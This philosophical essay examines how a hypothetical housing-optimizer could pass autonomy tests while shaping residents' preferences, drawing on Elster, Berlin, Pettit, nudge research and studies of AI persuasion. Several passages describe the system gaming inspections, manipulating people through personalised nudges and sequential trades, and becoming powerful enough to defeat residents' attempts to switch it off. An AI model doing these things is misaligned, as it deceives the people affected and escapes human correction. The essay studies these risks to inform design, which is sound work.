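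### Learning, self-discipline and the freedom to refuse

Some people who move into a flat learn that they like flats. Elster distinguishes this learning from adaptation by asking what happens if the person goes back. A farm labourer who was reluctant to move to the city may prefer it after a year there. If he has learned something about city life, he will still prefer it once he is back on the farm, but if he had only resigned himself to it, his old preference will return. Elster admits that the test is imperfect, because some addictions are irreversible too. A designer could still use it by giving each resident a trial year in a flat and a guaranteed return to her house, and recording her preference only after she returns. The test can't be run if a system has already demolished the houses.

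Elster does not object to people deliberately changing what they want, as Stoics and Buddhists advise, which he calls character planning. Someone who fails to get a promotion has adapted if she finds herself thinking that the top job wasn't worth having anyway. She is planning her character if she recognises her frustration and sets out to enjoy the free time her present job allows. Character planning usually means thinking better of what one has, while adaptation usually means thinking worse of what one missed. But Elster holds that, in general, one can distinguish the two only by how the change came about, and an inspector who arrives afterwards rarely has evidence of that.

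He does offer a test that relies on her circumstances instead. If a person wants to do something and is free to do it or not, then necessity can't have shaped her want. She has to know that she is free, so an optimizer can't pass by leaving one house on the market and telling nobody. But it could still pass by advertising a house that is two hours from work and rents for ten times as much as a flat.

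Elster assumes a rough notion of freedom and sets aside the difference between formal permission and real ability. If permission is enough, the resident is free to refuse the flat, and her want passes the test. Elster could accept this result, since he claims only to exclude adaptation and says that other disreputable mechanisms may have shaped the want. But she may adapt in the same way, with the same relief from frustration, whether getting a house is impossible or merely hopeless. If freedom means real ability, someone has to decide how difficult an option can be to take before it no longer counts as real. The test then depends on a standard of decent options, which Elster doesn't supply.

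In an essay in the same volume as Elster's, the economist Partha Dasgupta describes how exact this kind of control could be in theory. Under certain technical conditions, a state that knew everyone's preferences and possessions could redistribute income, announce a price for every good and let people trade, and they would all choose exactly what the state had planned. Dasgupta rejects the complaint that their freedom would be an illusion, because knowing what someone will choose doesn't mean she couldn't have chosen otherwise. He is right about that, but his state sets prices to serve the preferences people already have, whereas the housing system sets them so that people will give up on houses. Since people could refuse in both cases, the freedom to refuse can't explain what is wrong with the housing system.

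An optimizer could also exploit the timing of the inspection. It could close off houses for ten years, wait until residents stop wanting them, and then put decent, affordable houses on the market the week before the inspectors come. Elster would expect the residents to want houses again, because he treats adaptation as reversible. But if ten years of habit doesn't reverse, the residents would have all the freedom his test requires, and a preference created by necessity would pass his test.

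Elster tentatively proposes one more condition, that no two things should swap places in a person's preferences when her options change. The fox may go off grapes, but if he preferred raspberries to strawberries before, he shouldn't now prefer strawberries. The condition is also violated if a free civilian would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside comes to prefer being a guard even to being free. An inspector with a record of residents' earlier rankings could apply this condition, but it would also flag people who had honestly learned to prefer flats. And since it allows a preference to fade into indifference, the optimizer could pass by making residents stop caring where they live.

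### Telling people what is happening to them

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) thinks that Elster is right about the threat to autonomy but can't explain it. Elster's book treats autonomy as whatever remains after he has set aside the desires that suspect mechanisms produce, which doesn't explain why those mechanisms are suspect. They can't be suspect just because they are unconscious, since people don't consciously make themselves hungry, and their hunger doesn't threaten self-government.

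For Colburn, autonomy means deciding for yourself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person must be such that she would judge her commitments valuable if she reflected on them, and her reflection must be independent. She loses independence when the influence on her is covert, meaning that it can explain her preference only if she is unaware that it does. The fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour while knowing that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. Colburn borrows another example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. People come out wanting ice cream and thinking about how nice it is, and the real explanation doesn't occur to them.

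Suppose the housing system writes to the resident to tell her that it stopped the building of houses five years ago, that people in her position usually lose interest in them, and that it believes this has happened to her. She might be furious and want a house again, which is the effect Colburn would hope disclosure has. But she might think it over and find other reasons for liking the flat, such as its low heating bills and her best friend living downstairs. Colburn says of the cinema audience that once they know about the advertisements, the explanation of their desire has to change, and that some will find independent reasons for it. By that standard, the resident's preference is no longer covert. Yet her friend lives downstairs because there were no houses to move to, and the resident is weighing her reasons with tastes that the halt in building helped to form.

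She might also read the letter, believe it, and still feel nothing for gardens. Then the influence didn't depend on hiding the explanation from her, so it wasn't covert in Colburn's sense, even though it had the same effect on her. An optimizer that had to avoid covert influence would have reason to look for influences that keep working after people know about them.

This is consistent with Colburn's view, which treats the absence of covert influence as necessary for independence and leaves open whether it is sufficient. But a designer can't treat a disclosure letter as proof of autonomy. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, and they face a similar difficulty. Colburn also mentions a person who has failed to change his own wants and openly asks an expert in covert techniques to do it for him. He chooses to have the techniques used on him, even though they stay hidden.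 The housing case could be importantly different if residents had asked for help in wanting less before the houses disappeared.

### Whose contentment to discount

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used the idea of adaptation to criticize governments and aid agencies that judge policies by how satisfied people are. Sumner took his examples of the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife from Sen, who argued that people in lasting deprivation learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want no more than seems realistic. Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with about one in forty widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. The answers don't show whether the widows had stopped wanting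 better health or had only stopped complaining, but in either case a government that relied on them would have sent its doctors to the widowers.

Sen and Nussbaum mean something broader than sour grapes. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes people as having adapted when they feel better about their lives than their circumstances warrant, whether or not they ever wanted more. Judging what circumstances warrant requires a standard that doesn't depend on how people feel. Sen and Nussbaum use capabilities, the things a person is really able to do and be. Nussbaum lists central ones, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, that she thinks every government should secure up to a threshold. An optimizer judged by this standard would get no credit for contentment in a slum. It could probably still move everyone into small, identical flats if they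 were warm, safe and near a clinic. Nussbaum generally wants governments to provide capabilities and let people decide whether to use them, so the standard wouldn't entitle the optimizer to force better lives on anyone.

Several philosophers think this distrust of adapted preferences has gone too far. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adapted preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that a person's own appraisal of her preferences can separate the good ones from the bad. This is sensible advice for someone who has lost an option. A pianist who injures a hand and comes to love conducting isn't fooling herself, and it would be odd to dismiss her new ambition. As a rule for an optimizer, however, it repeats the endorsement clause of the naive autonomy item and has the same weakness.

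Elizabeth Barnes objects to the way people use the idea of adaptation against disabled people, many of whom say that their lives go well and that they wouldn't choose not to be disabled. She argues that critics who put this down to adaptation assume what they need to prove, that disability is bad for a person. One could dismiss the contentment of any minority in the same way. By her argument, an inspector couldn't infer that people who are happy in small flats must have adapted just because he wouldn't want to live in one. But it doesn't follow that the system may make people like small flats. In later work on causing disability, Barnes argues that even if a disabled life is no worse than any other, it is wrong to make an adult disabled without her consent, because doing so interferes with her without justification. Applied to housing, this would mean believing residents who say they are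 content while denying that the system had any right to make them so.

Serene Khader, who wrote in 2011 about programmes to empower women in poor countries, warns that outsiders may treat deprived people as if they had lost the ability to choose. A woman who eats last may be giving up food in return for security in her family, and that could be the best option she has. Khader is suspicious only of preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, and that people formed in bad conditions and would probably give up in better ones. Anyone who wants to change such preferences should decide how to do so together with the people who hold them. Under this account, the optimizer may promote flats as long as people can flourish in them. It may discuss people's tastes but must not quietly correct them, which restricts a system less if it is very good at discussion.

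Rosa Terlazzo tries to criticize unjust conditions without disrespecting the people who live under them. Her account places requirements on the options available to a person but not on which option she prefers. An outsider can then object to the disappearance of houses and still believe the resident who says she loves her flat. Under this account, the optimizer may close any option as long as the remaining options are good enough.

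### Protecting options whatever people want

Isaiah Berlin came to a similar view after first describing freedom, in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants. He later conceded that this was wrong, because it implied that one could make people free by conditioning them to lose the desires one had decided not to satisfy. On his revised view, a person's freedom depends on which options are open to her, whether or not she wants to take them.

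Elster thinks this goes slightly too far. He agrees that conditioning people doesn't free them, but he sees more reason to call people free if they have consciously trained themselves to want only what they can get. According to Costella's *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (2023), most theorists of freedom side with Berlin. One reason is that praising such serenity can hide oppression. Berlin's view has a practical advantage for designers, because a system gets no credit for extinguishing a desire. It has to keep options open, which raises the question of how many and which ones.

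Berlin listed several things that matter besides the number of doors: how hard each one is to go through, how important it is in the person's plan of life, how much value her society places on it, and whether other people opened or closed it deliberately. Difficulty accounts for the house at ten times the rent. But counting a door's importance to her plans makes her freedom depend on her wants again, because if her plans have shrunk to fit a flat, a house is no longer important to them. Berlin didn't think anyone could combine these factors into an exact measure.

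Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) gives the best-known account of which options a person needs to be autonomous. For Raz, an autonomous person has suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He explains adequacy with two imaginary people. One is a man who has fallen into a pit and will stay there for life with enough food. He can make only trivial choices, such as when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. The other is a woman on a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. She has no time to think about anything except survival, and any mistake could be fatal. Both make choices all day, but neither has an adequate range of options, which must include both large and small matters and leave room for choices that necessity doesn't dictate.

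An adequate range of options also needs variety. Raz remarks that a choice among hundreds of identical houses is no choice compared with one between a town flat and a suburban house, so forty floor plans for the same small flat wouldn't qualify. But the range needn't contain any particular option, so the optimizer can choose which ones to keep. Suppose a city could build ten types of home, a resident ranks the small flat sixth, and the rule requires five types that differ in ways that matter. Of the 252 possible sets of five, the flat is her favourite only in the one that combines it with the four types she likes even less. If that set is varied enough, it satisfies the rule, and the optimizer will find it. When everyone in a city has to choose from the same list, differences in taste give some protection, because a single list may not steer all of them to the intended option. That protection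 disappears when a system makes each person an individual offer.

Shrinking a person's options may not violate Raz's third condition, which requires her to be independent of coercion and manipulation. Raz describes manipulation as corrupting how a person reaches decisions without interfering with her options. Removing options does interfere with them, and it leaves her reasoning alone, so it may not count as manipulation. It may not count as coercion either, because it doesn't threaten her.

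Could a designer avoid these judgements by just counting? Costella traces the formal study of this question to the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, who in 1990 asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. They started from three conditions:

- any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, which is none;
- two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone;
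- adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Together, these conditions imply that only the number of options matters. By the first condition, {flat} and {house} offer equal freedom. Adding a cottage to each keeps them equal, so {flat, cottage} offers as much freedom as {house, cottage}. Repeating this step shows that any two sets of the same size are equal. The second condition then makes larger sets better than smaller ones.

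The rule doesn't mention preferences, so nobody can satisfy it by changing what people want. But it also gives trivial options as much weight as important ones. It ranks a choice of forty floor plans above a choice between a flat, a house and a cottage. Pattanaik and Xu saw this problem and blamed the third condition. Getting the use of a red car is a much bigger gain for someone who could otherwise travel only by train than for someone who already had a blue car. Sen objected that, under the rule, three dreadful options would offer as much freedom as three splendid ones, and he concluded that one can't measure freedom without considering how much people value their options.

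Using people's preferences to value the options brings back the problem of the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. Costella gives the example of a man who would rather be a doctor than a farmer, but comes to prefer farming after a new government bans the universities that teach medicine. One ranking from the literature compares two sets by pooling their options, finding the ones the person likes best, and counting how many of those each set contains. Before the man adapts, his favourite is being a doctor, which only the old set contains, so the score is 1 to 0 and the ban counts as a loss of freedom. After he adapts, his favourite is farming, which both sets contain, so the score is 1 to 1 and the ban no longer counts as a loss.

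Some economists have therefore proposed using the preferences that it would be reasonable for him to have. But there is no agreement on what counts as reasonable, and deriving the answer from his deeper values would require knowledge of them that even he may lack. Costella argues that his ordinary preferences are enough if they are used to judge how much each option adds to his ability to express himself. This might fix the ranking for a man whose sense of self was not changed by the ban. If the optimizer has spent years shaping what he would want to express, it's harder to see how anyone could use his preferences to tell what he has lost.

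### Open doors and a doorkeeper

Philip Pettit thinks Berlin should have taken his own argument further. Berlin denied that a prisoner can free himself by coming to like his cell. But on Berlin's view, a prisoner who flatters the warden into unlocking the door is free. Pettit finds this just as implausible, because the prisoner has again adjusted himself to someone else's power, by ingratiation instead of adaptation, and the warden can lock the door whenever his mood changes. Pettit concludes that freedom requires non-domination, which means that a person's options mustn't depend on the goodwill of anyone with unchecked power over them. By this standard, a slave with a kind master isn't free, however seldom the master interferes.

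This objection applies even to an optimizer that keeps every house on the market. If it could remove houses whenever that would raise its score, residents have them only because it currently calculates that removing them would not. They may learn to ingratiate themselves with it, for instance by reporting satisfaction so that it leaves them alone. Pettit allows that a government can have great power without dominating its citizens if they share control over how it uses that power. Residents might control the housing system in this way if they could change its objective, overrule its decisions or switch it off. But if the system is powerful enough to defeat any such attempt, their control also depends on the system not resisting, and nobody living under it is free in Pettit's sense. No clause in its objective could change that, because only the system itself would enforce the clause.

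Matthew Kramer replies to Pettit that power alone doesn't make anyone less free. He imagines a gentle giant who is strong and clever enough to subjugate his whole community but has no wish to, and goes off to live alone in the hills. Since the giant is extremely unlikely to interfere with anyone, Kramer sees no reason to call his neighbours unfree. If someone could build an optimizer as reliably harmless as the giant, Kramer would say people could live beside it in freedom, while Pettit would still say they lived at its mercy. The housing system, however, closes options whenever that raises its score. Judging by the satisfaction figures, this could happen often, so its residents are likely to face interference and would be less free on Kramer's view too.

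The residents' control also has to be more than formal. If they can still switch the system off, but years without houses have left them with no wish to do so, the system stays on because it changed what they want.

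## Arranging the choice so that people pick the planned option

The housing system could leave every house on the market at its old price and still fill its flats by changing how residents apply for a home. Economists use the term "choice architecture" for the defaults, order, wording and effort involved in a choice. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that governments and employers should design it to help people make better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. They called such a change a nudge. A planner who wants to save money can use the same techniques.

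A default is what people get if they do nothing. It can work because opting out takes effort, because people read it as a recommendation, or because giving up something already assigned to them feels like a loss. Sunstein's *Manipulation* describes a city that makes clean energy the default and lets customers opt out if they want to save money. Framing changes what people attend to. In another of Sunstein's examples, an estate agent gets tenants to focus on the monthly rent rather than the very high costs of water, electricity and repairs. Order works in a similar way, as when a cafeteria manager puts the salad at eye level.

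Added effort can have a large effect even if each obstacle is small. Sunstein calls it sludge when someone uses it to discourage a choice. If each of the six documents the housing system requires for a house makes a tenth of the remaining applicants give up, only 53% will finish the form. The others could have had a house, so they still pass the naive autonomy item if they say the flat is fine.

### Adjusting the choice to each person

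A paper form is the same for everyone, so residents can compare copies and a newspaper can print it. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the word "hypernudge" for digital choice architecture that a system keeps personalising as it collects data on how people respond. The housing system might detect that a resident spends longer on floor plans with a study. It could show her a flat with a desk by the window and, if she still leaves the page, show her a different picture on Sunday evening.

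Suppose the system has six ways of presenting a flat. Each would persuade a tenth of residents, and these groups overlap only by chance. Using the same presentation for everybody would persuade 10% of residents, while trying the next one on each person who hasn't yet agreed would persuade 47%. Much of this advantage comes from the system trying again after a refusal but stopping after an acceptance.

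Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, suggest that real-time profiling may make influence more powerful, but the evidence on personalisation is mixed. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, cite one study in which AI-written messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation made only a small difference. Even if the gain is modest, an inspector has to examine the rule that determines what each resident sees, because looking at a form is no longer enough to judge the system.

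### Two free trades that leave a person worse off

Presentation matters most when a person's own preferences don't settle the choice. Suppose a resident has a 70-square-metre flat in town (A), which she prefers to the same flat with 65 square metres (A-minus). She can't rank a village cottage (B) against either. The cottage is quiet and has a garden, the flat is near theatres and friends, and a difference of five square metres isn't enough to decide between them.

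The system offers her the cottage in exchange for her flat. The cottage isn't worse, so she may reasonably accept, and a favourable default makes this more likely. A year later the system offers her the 65-square-metre flat in exchange for the cottage. That isn't worse than the cottage either, and she accepts again. She made both trades freely, but she now has a home she ranks below the one she started with.

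This can happen because her preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. If she thought the large flat and the cottage exactly equal in value, she would think the smaller flat worse than the cottage and refuse the second trade.

The system can repeat the process. If she can't rank the cottage against any flat between 50 and 70 square metres, four rounds of two trades take her from 70 down to 50. She would refuse the next step because the cottage is clearly better than a flat of 45. But the system could then offer a slightly worse cottage that she can't rank against either size, and continue. At every step she picks from a set of options and approves of her choice. When an inspector asks whether she endorses the last flat, she compares it with that day's options, which no longer include the 70-square-metre flat.

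She can defend herself by considering the trades together. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, among others, has suggested that people with incomplete preferences should refuse any option that is worse than one they have already turned down. If she followed this rule, she would stay in the cottage. But she has to remember what she gave up and recognise that the new offer is worse. The system could make that harder by spreading the trades over ten years or by changing the kitchen, the view and the rent along with the floor area.

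Groups are open to steering by sequence even when every member has a complete ranking. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, lists among his examples a chairperson who arranges a series of votes to get the result he favours. Imagine a committee of three residents with these rankings:

| Resident | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | flats | terraces | cottages |
| Ben | terraces | cottages | flats |
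| Cal | cottages | flats | terraces |

If the committee first votes between terraces and cottages, terraces win and then lose to flats. If it starts with flats against terraces, flats win and then lose to cottages. If it starts with flats against cottages, cottages win and then lose to terraces. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any of the three chosen, even though every vote is fair.

### "As judged by themselves"

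Thaler and Sunstein answer the worry that nudges will serve the nudger by saying that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In the housing case, a form that leaves people in flats they dislike fails this test. The test is less useful if the form also influences what people come to like.

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people generally have settled preferences underneath their mistakes for a nudger to uncover. If he is right, a resident might approve of the flat because it was already ticked on the form, and might have approved of a house if that had been ticked instead. The criterion would then allow either form, and the system could use the cheaper one.

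In his 2018 reply to Sugden, Sunstein distinguished three kinds of case. Some nudges help people get what they already clearly want, as a satnav does. Others help with a self-control problem that people admit to. In the third kind of case, people would be content with the results of more than one nudge, or the nudge shapes the preferences by which they later judge it. Sunstein accepted that his criterion doesn't give a unique answer in these cases. He suggested inquiring directly into people's welfare, or finding out what informed people choose when they have to choose actively.

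He also thought that the first two kinds of case are common, which is a reasonable defence of most government nudges. It is less reassuring about an optimizer, because a system that searches for the highest score will do best where people's approval is easiest to produce, so it is likely to end up with many nudges of the third kind.

As with Bob's ratings, a designer has to decide whether to ask for a resident's judgement before or after the nudge. Before it, she may not have a view yet, or she may wrongly believe that the flats have no lifts. Afterwards, her judgement reflects what she has learned about the lifts along with every other effect of the nudge, so neither answer isolates the effect of being better informed.

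An experiment can help more than a change of timing. Suppose a city gives half its residents a form with a flat ticked, and 70% of them take a flat. The rest get a form with a house ticked, and 20% of them take a flat. If nobody avoids an option because it is the default, about 20% of residents want a flat either way, 30% want a house either way, and 50% keep whatever is ticked. The legal scholar and economist Jacob Goldin proposes learning from the people whose choices don't depend on the default. Here 60% of them want a house, which is some evidence for ticking the house. It is good evidence only if the people who keep the default have similar tastes, which the experiment can't show. The experiment does show that half the residents would have accepted either home, so their acceptance of a flat is weak evidence that it suits them.

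### If some influence is unavoidable

Every form needs some order and some default. Defenders of nudging often reply that choosing them deliberately is therefore not manipulative, but the case of Jones on the crowded subway car shows that this doesn't follow.

A better version of the argument is that if there has to be a default, it might as well be one that helps people. This supports the cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level for the children's health, but not a system that preselects the flat because flats are cheap to build.

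Designers can also choose an order without regard to its effects. If a list shows ten types of home in random order, the flat comes first on a tenth of the copies. Being first still helps it there, but every other type gets the same help. A surgeon can give both the survival rate and the fatality rate, and toss a coin to decide which to mention first. But designers who randomise also give up the defaults that do people good. A resident too ill to return the form would be better off with a home near her doctor than with one picked at random.

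A human official might put flats at the top of a list without thinking about it, but an optimizer scored on how many people take flats chooses the order by comparing scores. If the order affects what people take, that effect helps determine which order the optimizer uses. The designers can prevent this only by leaving the effect out of the score or by not letting the system set the order.

### Manipulation without an intention to deceive

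A designer could try to strengthen the autonomy requirement by forbidding manipulation as well as coercion. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and several of their definitions fit a person with a deliberate plan better than they fit an optimizer.

On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, a literal reading covers subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, but not guilt trips, because the victim still deliberates. A looser reading, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, includes graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview. The form with a ticked box falls between the two readings, because a resident might think it over carefully or sign it without a thought.

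Other philosophers regard manipulation as trickery. On Robert Noggle's early version of this view, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that the manipulator thinks govern them. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he makes Othello jealous without cause. An optimizer may have no view about what a resident ought to believe, in which case it can't be trying to make her beliefs fall short. Some versions use objective norms instead, so what matters is whether her belief is really faulty. By that standard, an advertisement that hides the heating costs would be manipulative, but the six documents still wouldn't be, because a resident who thinks getting a house will be tedious is correct.

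The documents are easier to understand as pressure. On the pressure account, a manipulator makes refusal difficult or awkward, but not so difficult that no reasonable person could refuse. Noggle's distinction between psychological and situational manipulation also helps explain them. Someone who fakes a suicide attempt to get into a psychiatric clinic deceives the police who bring him in. The admitting officer may not believe him, but once the police are at her desk, she has no workable alternative to admitting him. The housing system likewise changes the resident's situation in a way that makes giving up on a house a sensible response.

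Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition is close to Colburn's condition that influence must not be covert. It fits the hypernudge well, because a resident sees her own page but not the pages other people get, or the reason she got this one. The definition also doesn't require the system to intend anything. However, it leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which people usually notice. Some philosophers reply that in those cases the manipulator's intention is hidden. That reply wouldn't work for an optimizer, which may have no intention to hide, or for a nagging child, whose intention is obvious.

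*Interpersonal Manipulation*, by Klenk, gives the most useful account for this purpose. It defines manipulation as negligent influence. To avoid manipulating someone, an influencer has to meet two conditions. The method must be one that would help the other person recognise and act on reasons, and the influencer must be someone who would have chosen a different method if this one wouldn't. Klenk imagines a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. She meets the first condition but fails the second, because she would have used bad arguments if they had worked better. Klenk also counts the cafeteria manager as a manipulator, though he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong.

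A system scored only on take-up fails the second condition even if all its messages so far have been true and relevant, because it picks messages for their effect and will stop giving good reasons as soon as something else works better. A resident who received good reasons and acted on them may have nothing to complain about, but the designer also needs to know what the system will do to the next resident.

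Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the hidden aim of moving people towards one side in conversations about public policy, and told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation. Even so, 8.8% of its replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. When the researchers told it to use such cues, 30.3% did. Another language model counted the cues, and the researchers checked its judgements against human ones. On these policy questions, Gemini was no more effective when told to manipulate, and with either set of instructions it generally influenced people more than a set of one-sided information cards did. A ban on manipulative cues might therefore leave much of a system's influence in place.

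Forbidding manipulation might not match what autonomy requires. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation has little to do with autonomy, because it usually leaves the victim to make her own choice. One reply is that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve the ends they have chosen for themselves. Manipulation also seems to support autonomy in some cases. In an example from the Stanford entry, Tonya has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner, and Irving manipulates her into staying away when she is tempted to go back. A strict ban would stop the housing system from doing what Irving does, and some residents might later regret the ban.

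### How much nudges and arguments achieve

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined 447 measured effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). If half of a group would have chosen an option anyway, an effect of that size would raise the share to roughly two-thirds.

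That average is probably much too high, because journals are more likely to publish trials in which a nudge worked. Correcting for a moderate bias lowers it to about 0.31, and correcting for a severe one lowers it to 0.03, which would raise the share from 50% to about 51%. Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) concluded that after a proper correction there is no evidence left that nudges work. The behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada consider an average over such different studies meaningless. Other critics accept that some nudges, particularly defaults, work very well, but say that researchers can't yet predict which ones will.

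Government trials are a useful check because a nudge unit can report all its results, including the disappointing ones. In 2022 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials in academic journals with the full records of two large American nudge units. The units' nudges worked on average, but their effects were much smaller than those in the journals, and selective publication explained much of the difference.

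For an optimizer, the average effect of nudges matters less than how much their effects vary. Suppose the true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A system that could measure 100 nudges accurately and use only the best would get an effect of about 0.5, which is more than the uncorrected average. Nobody knows whether real nudges vary that much, and some of the variation between published trials is noise. So neither the disappointing averages nor the few striking successes show how much influence a capable system would have.

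Conversation seems to be more powerful, at least in the short run. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was human or AI. In the first, the partner tried to change their minds about a British policy question. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further.

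The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI systems wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people mostly couldn't tell which ones were false.

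This makes it harder to separate reasons from manipulation. An unrestricted AI conversation contains 37 claims on average, and a resident who hears that many about small flats seems to have heard a well-argued case. If some of the claims are false, she has been misled, but even if all of them are true, she can't examine them as fast as they arrive. Limiting the length and speed of messages would give her more time, and in the experiment this removed the AI's advantage over the best human group.

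These results don't show that an AI can talk anyone into anything. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, but the rest still did not. All the participants had signed up for paid surveys, and changing an opinion about policy disrupts a person's life much less than changing her home. In the experiment with real money, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 21p, compared with about 7p for professional fundraisers.

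The AI's effect in the policy experiments also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months later. By then the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A designer could therefore make endorsement harder to produce by asking for it months after the system last spoke to the resident. That would do little for someone who had signed a ten-year lease on the evening of the conversation. The system would also have to avoid talking to the resident in the meantime, and the experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

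## Changing the person, as in the manipulation cases of the free-will debate

A resident who is persuaded in one evening to lease a small flat may return to her old opinion of small flats by spring. A system that could change her underlying values wouldn't have to keep persuading her. She would choose the flat from a full list of homes, on a neutral form, and keep approving of it for as long as the new values lasted.

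Philosophers have imagined changes of this kind for decades, mostly to answer a different question, which is whether anyone can be free and morally responsible if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists think someone can be, and incompatibilists disagree. Both sides test their views on stories about people whose values someone else has installed.

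### The cases

Robert Kane's version comes closest to the housing system's campaign. Kane distinguishes constraining control, which forces people to act against their will, from covert non-constraining control, which gets people to want what the controller wants while they feel that they have made up their own minds. His example, which McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* quotes at length, is the community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. Its members do whatever they like, nobody punishes or coerces them, and they are satisfied with the desires they have. But the community has conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. Its founder calls it "the freest place on earth". The members would easily pass the naive autonomy item, but Kane thinks that their wills aren't their own, because their controllers created their purposes.

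Alfred Mele's case, from his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), concerns an adult who already has values of her own. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after many years of reflection she cares more about other things. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he secretly has brainwashers erase her competing values and install Ann's. Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm, but her new values support it when she reflects on it, and she supposes that her old life had gone stale. The two women now have the same values about work and would reach the same verdict on reflection. They differ in how they came by those values, and Mele concludes that the dean has violated Beth's autonomy.

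Mele later built a darker pair of cases with the same structure, which *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) includes in its survey of the debate. Chuck enjoys killing people, and when he was younger he freely set out to become wholehearted about cruelty. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth until a team of psychologists replaces her values with Chuck's overnight, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, checks this desire against her values, finds it fits them perfectly, and kills him. Many people who blame Chuck will not blame Sally.

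Derk Pereboom uses a series of cases that move gradually from manipulation to ordinary life. In each one, Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons. He is equally selfish every time, acts in character, and doesn't have an irresistible desire. He wants to have the desire he acts on, he would have chosen differently if some of his reasons had been different, and he can usually restrain himself for moral reasons. These are the main conditions compatibilists have proposed for responsibility. Pereboom holds them fixed and varies only the cause of Plum's selfish reasoning.

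| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | The neuroscientists who created him produce his mental states from moment to moment by radio. |
| 2 | The neuroscientists who created him programmed him in advance and can't control him directly. |
| 3 | His family and community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist. |
| 4 | He had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true. |

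In Mele's zygote case, the designer acts before the person exists. A goddess named Diana knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and all its laws, and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman named Mary, choosing its atoms so that it grows into a man who brings about the event. Thirty years later this man, Ernie, thinks carefully about whether to do the act that will cause the event, decides that it is best, and does it. He is sane, well informed and self-controlled, and nobody has tampered with his mind since he was conceived. Unlike Beth, who lost values she had held for years, Ernie never had different values.

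### The argument

From cases like these, incompatibilists draw an argument that De Marco and Cyr state roughly as follows:

1. The manipulated person is neither free nor responsible for what she does.
2. Nothing that matters to freedom or responsibility separates her from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. Therefore, ordinary people in a deterministic world are neither free nor responsible for what they do.

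Pereboom supports the second premise by comparing each case in his series with the next. If Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists control him directly, a delay between their work and the murder shouldn't make him responsible. Strict training is a slower kind of programming, and ordinary causes determine Plum's act just as surely as training does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* explains that each step relies on treating like cases alike.

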